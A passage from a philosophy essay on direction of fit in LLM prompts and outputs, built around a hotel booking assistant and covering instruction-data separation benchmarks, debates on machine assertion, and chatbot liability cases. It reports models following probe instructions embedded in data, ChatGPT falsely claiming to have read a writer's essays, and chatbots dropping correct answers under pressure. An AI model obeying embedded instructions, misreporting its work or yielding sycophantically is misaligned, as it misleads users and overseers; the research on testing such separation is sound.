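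Some prompts have a human addressee in any case. A guest who fills in a booking form on a hotel's website is making a request to the hotel, not the form. The guest who types (3) can likewise be asking the hotel for a room through its assistant. This explanation doesn't work for a student who asks a chatbot to shorten his essay, because he isn't asking anyone at the chatbot's company.

### What the user's desire contributes

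On Searle's 1983 account, the guest's prompt gets its ↑ direction from the desire it expresses for a double room on 12 May. The account applies even if the model has no attitudes of its own, because the desire is the guest's.

Suppose the guest wants the room for the 13th but types "12" by accident, and the model books the 12th. The model has carried out her request, and the mistake is hers, like that of the wife who writes "butter" on the shopping list when she wants margarine. To see this, we need to know what the guest typed as well as what she wanted.

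Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, point out that people judge a model's reply by whether it matches what they want, not what they typed, and so treat the prompt as an imperfect sign of the user's intent. This is a sensible way to judge helpfulness. A good assistant might have noticed that the guest's attached flight details were for the 13th and asked which date she meant. But a request can be satisfied by an outcome that disappoints the person who made it.

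The desire may also be missing. Suppose a technician types "Book a double room for 12 May" to test whether a website works. He doesn't want a room and plans to cancel the booking at once. If the system replies with a list of restaurants, it still hasn't done what he asked. Yet he only wants to know whether the system responds properly, and he would learn that from a failure as well as from a booking. His message expresses a desire he doesn't have, just as a lie expresses a belief the liar doesn't have.

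Programs now write prompts too. A travel company's software might detect a cancelled flight and send the hotel's assistant the message "Please book a double room for tonight" before anyone at the company knows about the cancellation. Nobody has a desire about this particular room. As with the station announcement, we can explain why the message calls for a booking by appealing to either the general intentions of the people who set up the software or the company's responsibility for what it sends.

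### An instruction to somebody else

"Please confirm by phone" (4) comes from the email that the guest attached. Suppose her employer sent her the email to check that she has arranged her trip. The line is then his request to her, and it has the ↑ direction because she is supposed to confirm. The model isn't supposed to confirm anything. At most it should mention to her that her employer asked for confirmation by phone.

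That report would have the word-to-world direction (↓). If the model writes "Your employer would like you to confirm by email", it has misstated the employer's request and has to correct its own sentence. One reader may therefore have to carry out an imperative that another reader only has to describe.

Šekrst and Karlić took messages that people had typed into ChatGPT as requests, such as "Translate the song", and passed them to another model for labelling. The second model was given the messages as texts to classify, and the researchers wrote in the labelling prompt that they were "NOT instructions" for it to follow. The people who wrote the messages hadn't changed their minds about what they wanted, but they weren't addressing the second model.

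The guest can turn the line into an instruction to the hotel's assistant by writing "Do what the email asks". She is then making her own request and using the email to specify its content. The assistant should arrange a phone call if it can, or tell her that it can't. It should do this because she asked, not because the email contains an imperative.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the company's rules first, then a developer's instructions, then a user's. By default, it gives no authority to quoted text, attached files or tool outputs, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A developer or user can explicitly give such text authority.

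Ranking and quotation are separate matters. If a guest writes "Quote me the price without tax", her request conflicts with the manager's rule (2), which ranks higher, so the assistant follows the rule. Both lines are still directives to the assistant, though it doesn't fulfil the guest's. The employer's line isn't ranked against either of them, because he wasn't addressing the assistant.

The difference between giving a line the lowest authority and giving it none matters when nothing higher in the ranking forbids the action. According to Zverev and colleagues, Eric Wallace and others proposed in 2024 that models should prioritize carrying out some inputs over others, with pure data at the bottom. If that meant treating line (4) as an instruction of the lowest rank, the assistant should make the phone call, since neither the manager nor the guest has told it not to. If the line has no authority,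 nobody has asked the assistant to phone, so it doesn't need a stronger order against phoning.

### Measuring the difference

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure whether a model treats supplied text as data rather than as instructions. In one example, the model is asked to classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. The text describes a product launch that left consumers unenthusiastic, and ends with "Tell me what a group of crows is called." A model that only classifies the text will hardly ever write "murder", the name for a group of crows, so if the word appears, the model has almost certainly followed that instruction.

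They call the added sentence a probe and the telltale word a witness. They give the model each probe twice, once among the instructions and once in the data. Ideally, the model should answer the probe only when it appears among the instructions. They built the dataset's 9,160 items from tasks that GPT-4 had helped to generate and 100 probes that they wrote by hand.

In theory, separation is the average difference between everything the model might write in the first case and everything it might write in the second. Nobody can compute that for real models, so they count witnesses instead:

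- separation = probes answered as instructions but not as data ÷ probes answered as instructions
- utility = probes answered as instructions ÷ all probes

Suppose we try 100 probes. The model answers 90 of them when they are instructions, so its utility is 90/100, or 0.90. When we put those 90 probes in the data, it wrongly answers 27 and leaves 63 unanswered, so its separation is 63/90, or 0.70. The ten probes that it couldn't answer even as instructions don't count towards separation, because leaving them unanswered doesn't show that the model treated them as data.

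We need both separation and utility, because a model that answers only 10 of the 100 probes when they appear as instructions, and none of those 10 when they appear as data, has a perfect separation of 1.00 but a utility of only 0.10. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that a model that refused every prompt would never produce a witness, so it would seem to separate instructions from data perfectly if we looked only at how often it answered probes in the data.

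The first results are now mainly of historical interest. With the task in the system prompt and the text in the user's message, separation ranged from 13.3% to 73.2% across nine models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% when Zverev and colleagues marked the two parts and told it to follow only the first. Further training raised the average for the seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

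The low scores partly reflect how the test assigned the roles. Developers train chatbots to answer their users, and the question about crows came at the end of the user's message. If a person sent that message, a reader could reasonably think she had pasted in a text and then asked a separate question. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. GPT-4 did much better once the prompt marked which text was data, which is consistent with this explanation, although the model may also have had an advantage on a dataset it had helped create.

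Older models sometimes followed the wrong part of a prompt even when the parts were clearly labelled. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate, proofread or rewrite texts that themselves contained questions or tasks. They labelled the request "Instruction" and the text "Input". A model asked to translate a question should produce a translated question, not an answer. When the input was a long passage ending in a question, GPT-4o did what it was asked in at most 7% of cases, depending on the task, and mostly answered the question instead. It did far better with mathematical problems, translating 96% of them as asked.

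*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) proposes that the meaning of a model's output depends on how a human hearer takes it, since we can't assume that the model has intentions. This idea shouldn't be extended to prompts. If the model's response determined what kind of act a prompt is, a model that answered the question about crows would turn it into an instruction by answering, and answering could never be wrong. The separation score assumes that the people who wrote and arranged the text have already settled which parts are instructions.

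### Marking who said what

An ordinary language model converts a word into the same list of numbers whether the word comes from the manager's instructions or a guest's email, so it has to infer the difference from the surrounding text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, partly tells the two apart. The statistical distance between its internal states for instructions and for user text rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at the ninth, then fell in later layers. But the two sets of texts also differed in content. The distance at the first layer is presumably due to their wording, because the model has hardly begun to process them there.

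*ASIDE*, by Zverev and colleagues, changes the numbers that represent text inside the model. The software labels each piece of text as instruction or data, for instance by treating every email as data. The model then applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for the data, so the same word is represented differently depending on its source. After ordinary training on tasks, one small model, Qwen3 8B, had a separation score of 71.4%, compared with 45.3% for a version that had only markers and an explanation in the prompt. The largest gain, 44.1 percentage points, is less impressive than it looks because that model's utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%.

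Training a model to rank its sources also helps. On the same dataset, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that trained Llama models carried out about 12% to 14% of the probes in the data, roughly a fifth of the standard version's rate. The trained models also received their text with special markers that the standard one didn't, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

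All these methods require somebody to label which text is which. In ordinary chats, users often paste in a text and keep typing underneath it. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied what happens when nothing marks where the pasted text ends. They asked 20 models to edit 300 texts, each followed by a casual remark from the user that wasn't part of the text. Every model worked the remark into some of its edited versions, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%.

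In one case, a user remarked "I barely slept last night", and the model's revision of his technical question began "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified". He had told only the assistant how he felt, but the revised question would have told the readers of a technical forum. Both sentences have the word-to-world direction, but he never meant to make the second statement.

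A blank line before the remark didn't significantly reduce the error in any model. Markers around the pasted text reduced it in 19 of the 20 models, for example from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, both rates fell to zero. Most models had more trouble keeping out remarks that resembled the text, such as a programmer's comment below a piece of code. A human editor given the same unmarked text might also get some of these cases wrong, since only the user knows for certain where his own words begin.

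Some software now records this information. Panthi and colleagues report that a chat box for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, marks a paste if it has more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. That rule would leave 100 of their 300 texts unmarked. It also can't separate copied text from the user's own remark if he writes the whole message in another program and pastes it in at once.

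## Statements of fact in model outputs

When the hotel's model writes "A double room costs 140 euros including tax" (5), the guest can check the sentence against the price list. If the listed price is 150 euros, the error is in the sentence, not the price. This looks like word-to-world fit (↓). If a human receptionist wrote (5), it would be an assertive and would have this fit for that reason. But many philosophers deny that a language model can assert anything. If they are right, either somebody else has asserted (5), or its fit comes from something other than an assertion.

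### True or false without a speaker

Some philosophers doubt that (5) has a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs can have literal meanings only if there are certain intentions behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. On this view, (5) doesn't give a price, so it isn't false if the room costs 150 euros.

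Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that words need little to be meaningful. If a user asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they count the answer as a true English sentence. They leave aside whether Claude means anything by it. They base their view on the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human speech, and they point out that people also say words that don't match what they have in mind. For example, a receptionist who means to say "fifteen" but says "fifty" has still given the guest a wrong number.

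Their evidence includes the way people criticise chatbots. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT claimed to have read every word and praised lines she had never written. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations, and Stone and Stojnić argue that this criticism assumes the output has its ordinary meaning. If the words meant nothing, ChatGPT couldn't have misquoted her. If Guinzburg supplied the meaning herself as she read, as an opponent could argue, the only false thing would be her interpretation.

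Being true or false doesn't give (5) a direction of fit. The trainee practising her English has nothing to take back if her sentence about breakfast is false. Likewise, the model could produce (5) as a line in a story that the guest had asked for. The words would mean the same and still not match the real price list, but nobody would want to correct them. So the meaning of (5) explains how it can match the price list, but we still have to explain why it is supposed to.

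### Reasons to call it a statement

The obvious explanation is that the model has stated a price. Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons in *Chatting with Bots* for taking this seriously. First, chatbots seem to be partly for giving information, since people wouldn't use them as they do if the answers weren't right often enough. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. We complain about a false price in an answer but not in a story, which suggests that we already separate outputs that present something as fact from outputs that don't. Third, chatbots behave much as people do after making a claim. If the guest objects that the website lists 130 euros, the model may explain that the website leaves out tax, or admit a mistake.

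This last reason is weaker than it looks. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 research by Sharma and others, who found that chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. A receptionist who changed the price whenever a guest objected wouldn't be standing by what he said. But Williams and Bayne use chatbots' behaviour only to show that there is a stronger case for saying that chatbots make statements than that clocks or recorded messages do, and they don't claim that behaviour proves anything by itself.

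### Deciding what to say

In 1973, Bernard Williams tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". He was discussing a machine, and added that he should have put heavy scare quotes around "assertions" when describing its outputs. Mallory (2023) explains in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that, on Williams's argument, someone can assert a thing sincerely only if they could have chosen to be insincere. A receptionist can quote the right price or lie to get rid of a guest. If the model has no such choice, (5) isn't an assertion even when the price is right.

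This objection only requires speakers to be capable of beliefs and intentions, so lies don't refute it. Williams and Bayne illustrate the need for intentions with ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants neither understand the sentence nor intend to produce speech.

Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, partly because they lack intentions and interests of their own. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak 2025) reports, however, that Gubelmann also holds that an utterance's meaning rests on a community's practices, and that a model can in principle learn from the traces these practices leave in its training data. On a view that combines these claims, (5) can be an accurate or inaccurate sentence about the price, but nothing the model believes or decides requires it to be accurate.

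Williams and Bayne reply that the capacities behind assertion come in degrees. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "Zoo!" She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo, but she may have only a faint idea of what other people know, and she isn't protecting her reputation for accuracy. They compare her to a child who can take a few hesitant steps but can't yet fully walk. They call her utterance a proto-assertion and think chatbots make proto-assertions too.

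They apply this reply to each requirement. Someone blind from birth can partly understand "red", so a model might partly understand words for things it has never encountered. Animals and people with delusions may have belief-like states, and there is some experimental evidence that language models have belief-like and intention-like states. Grice's account of assertion requires the speaker to have intentions about what the hearer will recognise, which children under three arguably can't form. If toddlers can proto-assert, proto-assertion may require only some sensitivity to what the hearer needs to know.

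Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject degrees of this kind. They call promising and asserting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions" and doubt that anything can be partly a speech act. But their view implies that at some moment a child goes from never having asserted anything to asserting things just as adults do. Such a moment could exist even if we couldn't find it, though Williams and Bayne find it more plausible that the ability emerges piece by piece.

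We can identify the direction of fit without settling this. If the toddler says "Zoo!" after a trip to a farm, her mother will say, "No, that was the farm." The word has to match the outing, whether or not we call it an assertion. But calling it a "proto-assertion" doesn't explain which of the child's partial abilities makes the word answerable to the outing, or which feature of the model does the same for (5).

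### A function and something to lose

According to *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), an entity is capable of assertion only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and those who interact with it can sanction it.

They hold that the outputs of a model with only pretraining have no descriptive function. Given the words "A double room costs", such a model continues with a likely price. If its function is only to produce likely text, "140 euros" may be a good continuation whatever the hotel charges. Further training for correctness or groundedness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function.

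Groundedness roughly means keeping to the sources supplied, which does not guarantee correctness. Suppose the system prompt contains last year's price list, with a price of 140, and the hotel now charges 150. Then (5) is well grounded but incorrect. It would succeed if its only function were to match the list in the prompt, but the guest needs it to match what she will have to pay.

According to Williams and Bayne, the sanction requirement means that people must keep track of how credible the asserter is, the asserter must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think that people can track a chatbot's credibility, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to it because human judgements shape them during training. But they see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. It would probably be bad only for a chatbot that was conscious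 or cared about something.

To show that keeping track and being sensitive aren't enough for assertion, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it seems implausible that it makes assertions or that pressing the button sanctions it.

In a keynote talk, Schlangen (2025) makes the related claim that something isn't a commitment unless breaking it can have consequences, though these may be as slight as mild annoyance. A wrong price will annoy a guest, but Butlin and Viebahn require consequences that are bad for whoever made the assertion.

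Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer asserts nothing, but they think this is because it lacks other abilities, such as defending or explaining a reading and switching between reporting and telling stories. They say that if we imagine a thermometer with such abilities, the intuition that it can't even proto-assert begins to weaken. That may be true, but Butlin and Viebahn could answer that this thermometer would still have nothing to lose.

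The thermometer's reading has the ↓ direction of fit and a thermostat's setting has the ↑ direction, although neither device asserts or orders anything. If the thermometer reads 21 degrees in a room that is at 17, the reading is wrong, and we correct it rather than heat the room. When a thermostat is set to 21 in the same room, we heat the room. If this analysis is right, a descriptive function is enough to give (5) its word-to-world fit. Being open to sanction would matter only for whether we should also call (5) an assertion.

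### Training history or present use

A thermometer is built to measure temperature, but a language model's purpose is less clear. Its developers may have trained it for one thing while a hotel uses it for another. Butlin and Viebahn consider a model's training when asking whether its outputs have a descriptive function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues against relying on a system's history in this way.

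The abstract is mainly about what a model's internal states represent, but it begins with whole systems. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A part of a system can also have a function without anyone knowing how it contributes. Roman concrete lasted in seawater because certain minerals in it formed structures that resisted cracking. The builders couldn't have known about those structures, but according to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function because it served the builders' purpose.

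Suppose the Harbour Hotel quotes prices on its website using a model that has only been pretrained, and the model writes that a double room costs 140 euros when the price is 150. If an output's function comes only from training, this one may have done what it was for, since 140 was a likely number. But it has failed if its function comes from its present use, and the guest and the hotel would surely both say it failed.

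Suppose a novelist takes a model that its developers trained for correctness and has it invent room prices for an imaginary hotel. Nothing has gone wrong if these prices match no real hotel. Someone who thinks functions come from training can explain this too, because developers also reward good fiction when a user asks for it, so the model's outputs could have different functions in response to different requests. But this doesn't explain the case of the hotel that bought the wrong kind of model.

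Present use alone is too weak a test for having a function, though. If a guest rolls dice to find out what a room costs and gets the wrong number, the roll isn't a false report of the price. One difference is that the hotel offers its assistant to guests as a source of prices, while nobody has offered them the dice as one. So it seems to matter who puts a system to use, and whether they are in a position to tell people what they want to know. Training still matters to guests, because it helps explain why they can expect the assistant's answers to be right.

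### Speaking for the hotel

If it matters that the hotel offers the assistant's answers to guests, perhaps (5) is the hotel's own assertion, which the model only delivers. Philip Nickel proposed an account of this kind in 2013. Williams and Bayne report that he compares such cases to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father is responsible for what she says. For machines, Nickel places the responsibility with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

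Green and Michel discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. They hold that the department implicitly endorses the system's output. The Harbour Hotel's assistant is similar, since the hotel put it on its website to quote prices. On this account, (5) gets its ↓ direction from the hotel's assertion, much as the spokesperson's statement about the kitchen inspection did.

With general-purpose chatbots, it is hard to find a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a proxy speaks. Suppose a student asks a chatbot what a hotel room in Paris cost in 1890, and it answers "about five francs". The company that runs the chatbot has no opinion about the price, the student is the one asking, and the people whose writing went into the training data weren't talking to him. Ori Freiman points out that an algorithm generates such answers without direct human involvement,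 unlike a recorded announcement. The answer is still wrong if rooms cost ten francs.

Williams and Bayne conclude that the proxy account works, at best, only where somebody has endorsed a system's outputs in advance. Its defenders could accept this limit, as Nickel's "nobody at all" suggests. But they would then need another explanation of why the answer about Paris is wrong, which might also cover (5).

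The hotel does not endorse everything its assistant says. If the assistant tells a guest that Lyon is the capital of France, it would be strange to say the hotel claimed this. If the hotel writes on its website, "Our assistant can make mistakes. Please check prices at the desk," it has arguably endorsed none of the assistant's prices, but a price the assistant states is still wrong if the hotel charges a different one.

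Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty, as do Williams and Bayne. Someone who reads from a script only conveys another person's assertion, but a representative who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her principal believes, and people can blame her if she gets this wrong. The model doesn't fit either description well. Nobody at the hotel wrote (5), so the model isn't reading from a script. To be like the representative, it would need the understanding and attitudes that the proxy account was supposed to make unnecessary.

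In Arora's 2024 version of the account, machines are channels, and even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions. Williams and Bayne object that this overlooks how much more chatbots can do. That is a reasonable objection to calling (5) a proxy assertion. But a talking clock that is an hour slow is also wrong, so an account of direction of fit should probably treat clocks and chatbots alike in this respect.

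### Pretending that the model speaks

Mallory thinks that chatbot output is literally meaningless, and that users make sense of it through make-believe. He relies on Kendall Walton's theory, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players of a game are to imagine. Children playing with a doll, for example, are to imagine that it is a baby. In the same way, the guest who reads (5) is to imagine that a booking assistant has told her a price. She needn't have false beliefs about the program, just as a theatregoer who cries at a character's death doesn't believe that anyone has died.

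Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory finds it more plausible that she knew what the program was and didn't want a colleague watching while she typed about personal matters.

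A guest who asks about prices usually wants to know them, so Mallory has to explain how a game could inform her. He points out that we sometimes pretend in order to learn about the real world. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. We also treat a pocket calculator as if it answered our questions, although it doesn't know what numerals are. We can trust its outputs because they reliably match the correct answers. If the model's outputs matched the hotel's prices as reliably, the guest could learn from (5) what a room costs.

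On this account, the booking assistant is a fictional character, so its assertion has the ↓ direction only within the game. Outside the game, the guest's belief about the price and anything she then tells her employer have to match the price list. Mallory holds that a sentence such as "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false but still conveys when the film is on.

Williams and Bayne complain that Mallory recognises no deep difference between chatbots and calculators. He accepts this, and regards newer chatbots as more convincing characters. A bigger problem for using make-believe to explain the fit of (5) is that some guests aren't pretending. One guest might play along with the assistant while another believes she is writing to a member of staff, as Mallory admits some people do. If both receive the wrong price, both need the same correction. Mallory could answer that a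 faulty calculator gives wrong results no matter what its users imagine. But the results are wrong because of what the calculator is supposed to do, and the make-believe only explains how people manage to use it.

### Whether the speaker has to care

A defender of machine assertion might concede that models have no beliefs but say that they make "quasi-assertions", which inform people just as well as assertions do. Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that they learn in the same way.

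In Almotahari's view, when an assertion succeeds as it should, the speaker takes the hearer's purpose into account and tries to get things right for the hearer. He calls this attitude discursive respect. In a conversation, we owe this respect to anyone who has it for us, since otherwise we would benefit from their cooperation without doing our share. A guest who walks off while a receptionist is in the middle of a sentence owes the receptionist an apology or an explanation, but a user who closes the browser tab while a model is answering owes the model nothing. Almotahari infers that the model has no discursive respect for the user, because otherwise the user would owe it the same. The model therefore can't cooperate in the way he thinks assertion requires.

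The inference from what we owe the model to what it has is open to doubt. Almotahari concedes that when we communicate respectfully with very young children and pets, they don't have to return the respect, because they aren't equal partners. So what we owe in a conversation depends partly on what we are talking to. We might owe the model nothing because we can't hurt it, even if it adapts its answers to the guest's purpose and gets them right. Almotahari would reply that anything that could play the role of respect would also create the obligation to return it. But to find out what a room costs, the guest seems to need only answers that suit her question and are reliably true.

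He also argues that models don't fully understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Following Michael Dummett, he compares truth with winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand winning. Likewise, someone who could sort sentences into true and false, but didn't know how to aim at true ones in conversation, wouldn't understand truth. We could say that understanding truth requires grasping the word-to-world direction of fit. If he is right, the model doesn't grasp it, but neither does the thermometer, so this doesn't show that (5) lacks that direction of fit.

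Almotahari suggests that models may inform us as reliable clocks do, or through something like animal signals. A slow clock is wrong without asserting anything, and on this comparison (5) can be too. He uses "assertion" only in a technical sense, in which very young children don't assert things either, and he doesn't object to a looser everyday sense. His disagreement with Williams and Bayne about toddlers is therefore partly about what the word means.

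In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) prefer to loosen the theory of assertion. They imagine a bank's program that gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and find it natural to claim that the program "says" her score is low. Williams and Bayne report that Cappelen and Dever suspect theories of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", and expect that philosophers could find a notion of assertion that fits machines by setting aside incidental features of human communication. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop such a theory nor show that it would be better than the existing ones.

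For instance, we might count any output as an assertion if its function is to report something to people who rely on it. This would cover (5), Lucie's score and the thermometer's reading, and explain why they all have to match the facts. It wouldn't settle who is to blame when they don't, which is much of what the stricter theories are about.

### A wrong price

Suppose the guest reads (5), books a room and finds on arrival that it costs 150 euros. Most of these philosophers don't discuss direction of fit by name, so the table shows what their positions imply.

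| Position | Who asserts (5)? | Source of the ↓ fit | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | not the model | a descriptive function, if further training supplied one | an output has failed in its function |
| Proxy assertion (Nickel, Green and Michel, Arora) | the hotel | the hotel's assertion | the hotel has made a false statement |
| Mallory | a fictional assistant | the game; outside it, the guest's belief | a prop has misled the guest |
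| Williams and Bayne | the model, in a partial sense | the features of assertion that the model partly has | the model has made a false proto-assertion |
| Gubelmann | not the model | no attitude of the model's | the sentence is false |
| Almotahari | not the model | perhaps the same as for a clock | an unreliable signal |
| Cappelen and Dever | the model, in a looser sense | assertion without its incidental human features | the model has said something false |
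| Stone and Stojnić | left open | conventions supply only meaning and truth | the sentence is false |

Nobody listed in the table needs to say that the hotel should change its price to match (5). Who made the mistake depends on how the wrong number got into the answer.

The manager may have forgotten to update the price list in the system prompt. If so, the mistake is hers, as it was with the old check-out time, and correcting only the reply to this guest would leave the prompt wrong.

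If the prompt gives the price as 150 and the model writes 140, no person at the hotel has written or believed the wrong price. On the proxy account, the hotel has still made a false statement, and it has to tell the guest the right price. On the functional account, the system has malfunctioned, and somebody has to change it, for example by having it look up each price before it answers. These descriptions are compatible, so both repairs are needed.

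A developer might also have produced (5) while testing the assistant with an invented price list that included a price of 140. The sentence is false of the real hotel, but nobody has told a guest that this is the price of a room, and the test went as it should, so there is nothing to correct. The words are the same as before, and the model may be too, which is a reason to think that the fit of (5) depends at least partly on how the hotel uses the system.

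Correcting (5) is also harder for the model than for a receptionist. If the guest questions the price, the model can write, "I was wrong. A double room costs 150 euros." But if she has closed the tab, the model can't contact her, and in its next conversation it has no record of the mistake unless the software supplies one. A receptionist who notices his error in the evening can look up her number and call. If the model made the error, someone at the hotel has to notice it and call her.

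## Promises, requests, apologies and declarations in model outputs

If the price in (5) is wrong, somebody has to correct the words. Breaking the promise "I will hold the room until six" (6) may call for more than a correction. If the hotel sells the room at four, the guest still needs somewhere to sleep. For lines (6) to (9), we therefore have to ask who must act to satisfy the words and who is responsible if they aren't satisfied. When a human receptionist makes a promise, he usually has both roles. When a model produces the same words, the booking software may have to act while the hotel is responsible.

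### Three readings of "I will hold the room until six"

Line (6) could be a promise by the model, a promise by the hotel, with "I" standing for the hotel, or a forecast of what the booking system will do. Both promises have world-to-word fit (↑), and the forecast has word-to-world fit (↓).

Suppose the booking system releases unpaid rooms at four. The manager notices at two and writes to the guest, "We can only keep your room until four." If (6) was a forecast, this message fixes the mistake by giving the guest the correct information. If (6) was an undertaking, the message only warns her that the hotel is about to break it. The manager should have extended the hold or asked the guest to agree to the change. Most guests would expect that, since they wanted a room rather than information about the booking system.

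Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that a chatbot can make promises of its own. They imagine one that promises to help with a bicycle breakdown. When the bicycle breaks down, the chatbot may not remember the promise, and it may never have had the means to help. They conclude that chatbots without a lasting identity or the means to act should probably avoid commissives, but that commissives are acceptable as role-play in a story.

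The Harbour Hotel's assistant partly escapes these objections. It can get the booking software to hold the room, and the software will keep the hold even if the model never processes the conversation again. A receptionist can also record a hold, forget about it and go home. But if the hold fails, the guest can blame him the next morning, and he can pay for her taxi to another hotel. The model can't pay for anything unless the hotel lets it. Since the hotel is the one that can make up for a failure, (6) is most plausibly the hotel's undertaking. That reading assumes that the hotel has let the model make commitments on its behalf, and two legal cases bear on when a company has done this.

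### What the tribunal decided about Air Canada

The better-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets at full fare and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

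The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. It did not base its decision on a broken promise, although the *Washington Post* reported in a headline that the chatbot had "promised a discount" and that the airline now had to pay it. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave the customer untrue or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on this information and suffered a loss as a result.

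Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

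So the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as an inaccurate statement of the airline's policy (↓). It didn't have to decide whether anyone had promised a refund, or whether the chatbot believed or intended anything, because the relevant carelessness was the airline's. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what the tickets cost and what they would have cost at the bereavement fare. Keeping a promise of the reduced fare would have cost the airline the same amount, so the award is consistent with reading the answer as either a statement or a promise.

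Business Law Today cautions that this was "not a court decision". Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that supplied its terms might have had a defence. A customer still has to show that the company was careless and that she reasonably relied on what the chatbot wrote, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for everything their chatbots write. A guest who turned down another hotel because of (6) might be able to show both, without having to prove that the Harbour Hotel had promised her anything.

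### A chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan

A later case in China did concern a promise. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated its claim. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, translates its reply as "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." The chatbot also advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he sought 9,999 yuan and lost.

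According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, the court held that the promise bound neither the AI nor the company. It gave four reasons for not treating the promise as the company's:

- An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company hadn't used the model as a tool to form or convey a commitment of its own.
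- General expectations and business practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

The judgment was not public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so these reasons come from summaries. Like the Canadian tribunal, the court also considered carelessness, but it reached the opposite result. The company had displayed clear warnings that answers could be wrong and had used common techniques to make the answers more accurate, and Liang hadn't shown any loss.

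Only the first of the four reasons applies to every chatbot. The others depend on how a company presents its system, and the Harbour Hotel is in a different position from the company Liang sued. The hotel set up its assistant to take bookings, guests have good reason to rely on what the assistant tells them about holding a room, and the website may invite them to book through it. The second reason also seems to allow that a company can commit itself through a program, since otherwise the court would not have needed to check whether the company Liang sued had done so.

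A promise doesn't need legal force, as when someone promises to meet a friend for lunch. But if neither the company nor the model undertook to pay Liang, nobody breaks a commitment by not paying him. The chatbot's sentence then has the form of a promise but lacks the ↑ direction, and was at most a false forecast.

### "I will now run the tests"

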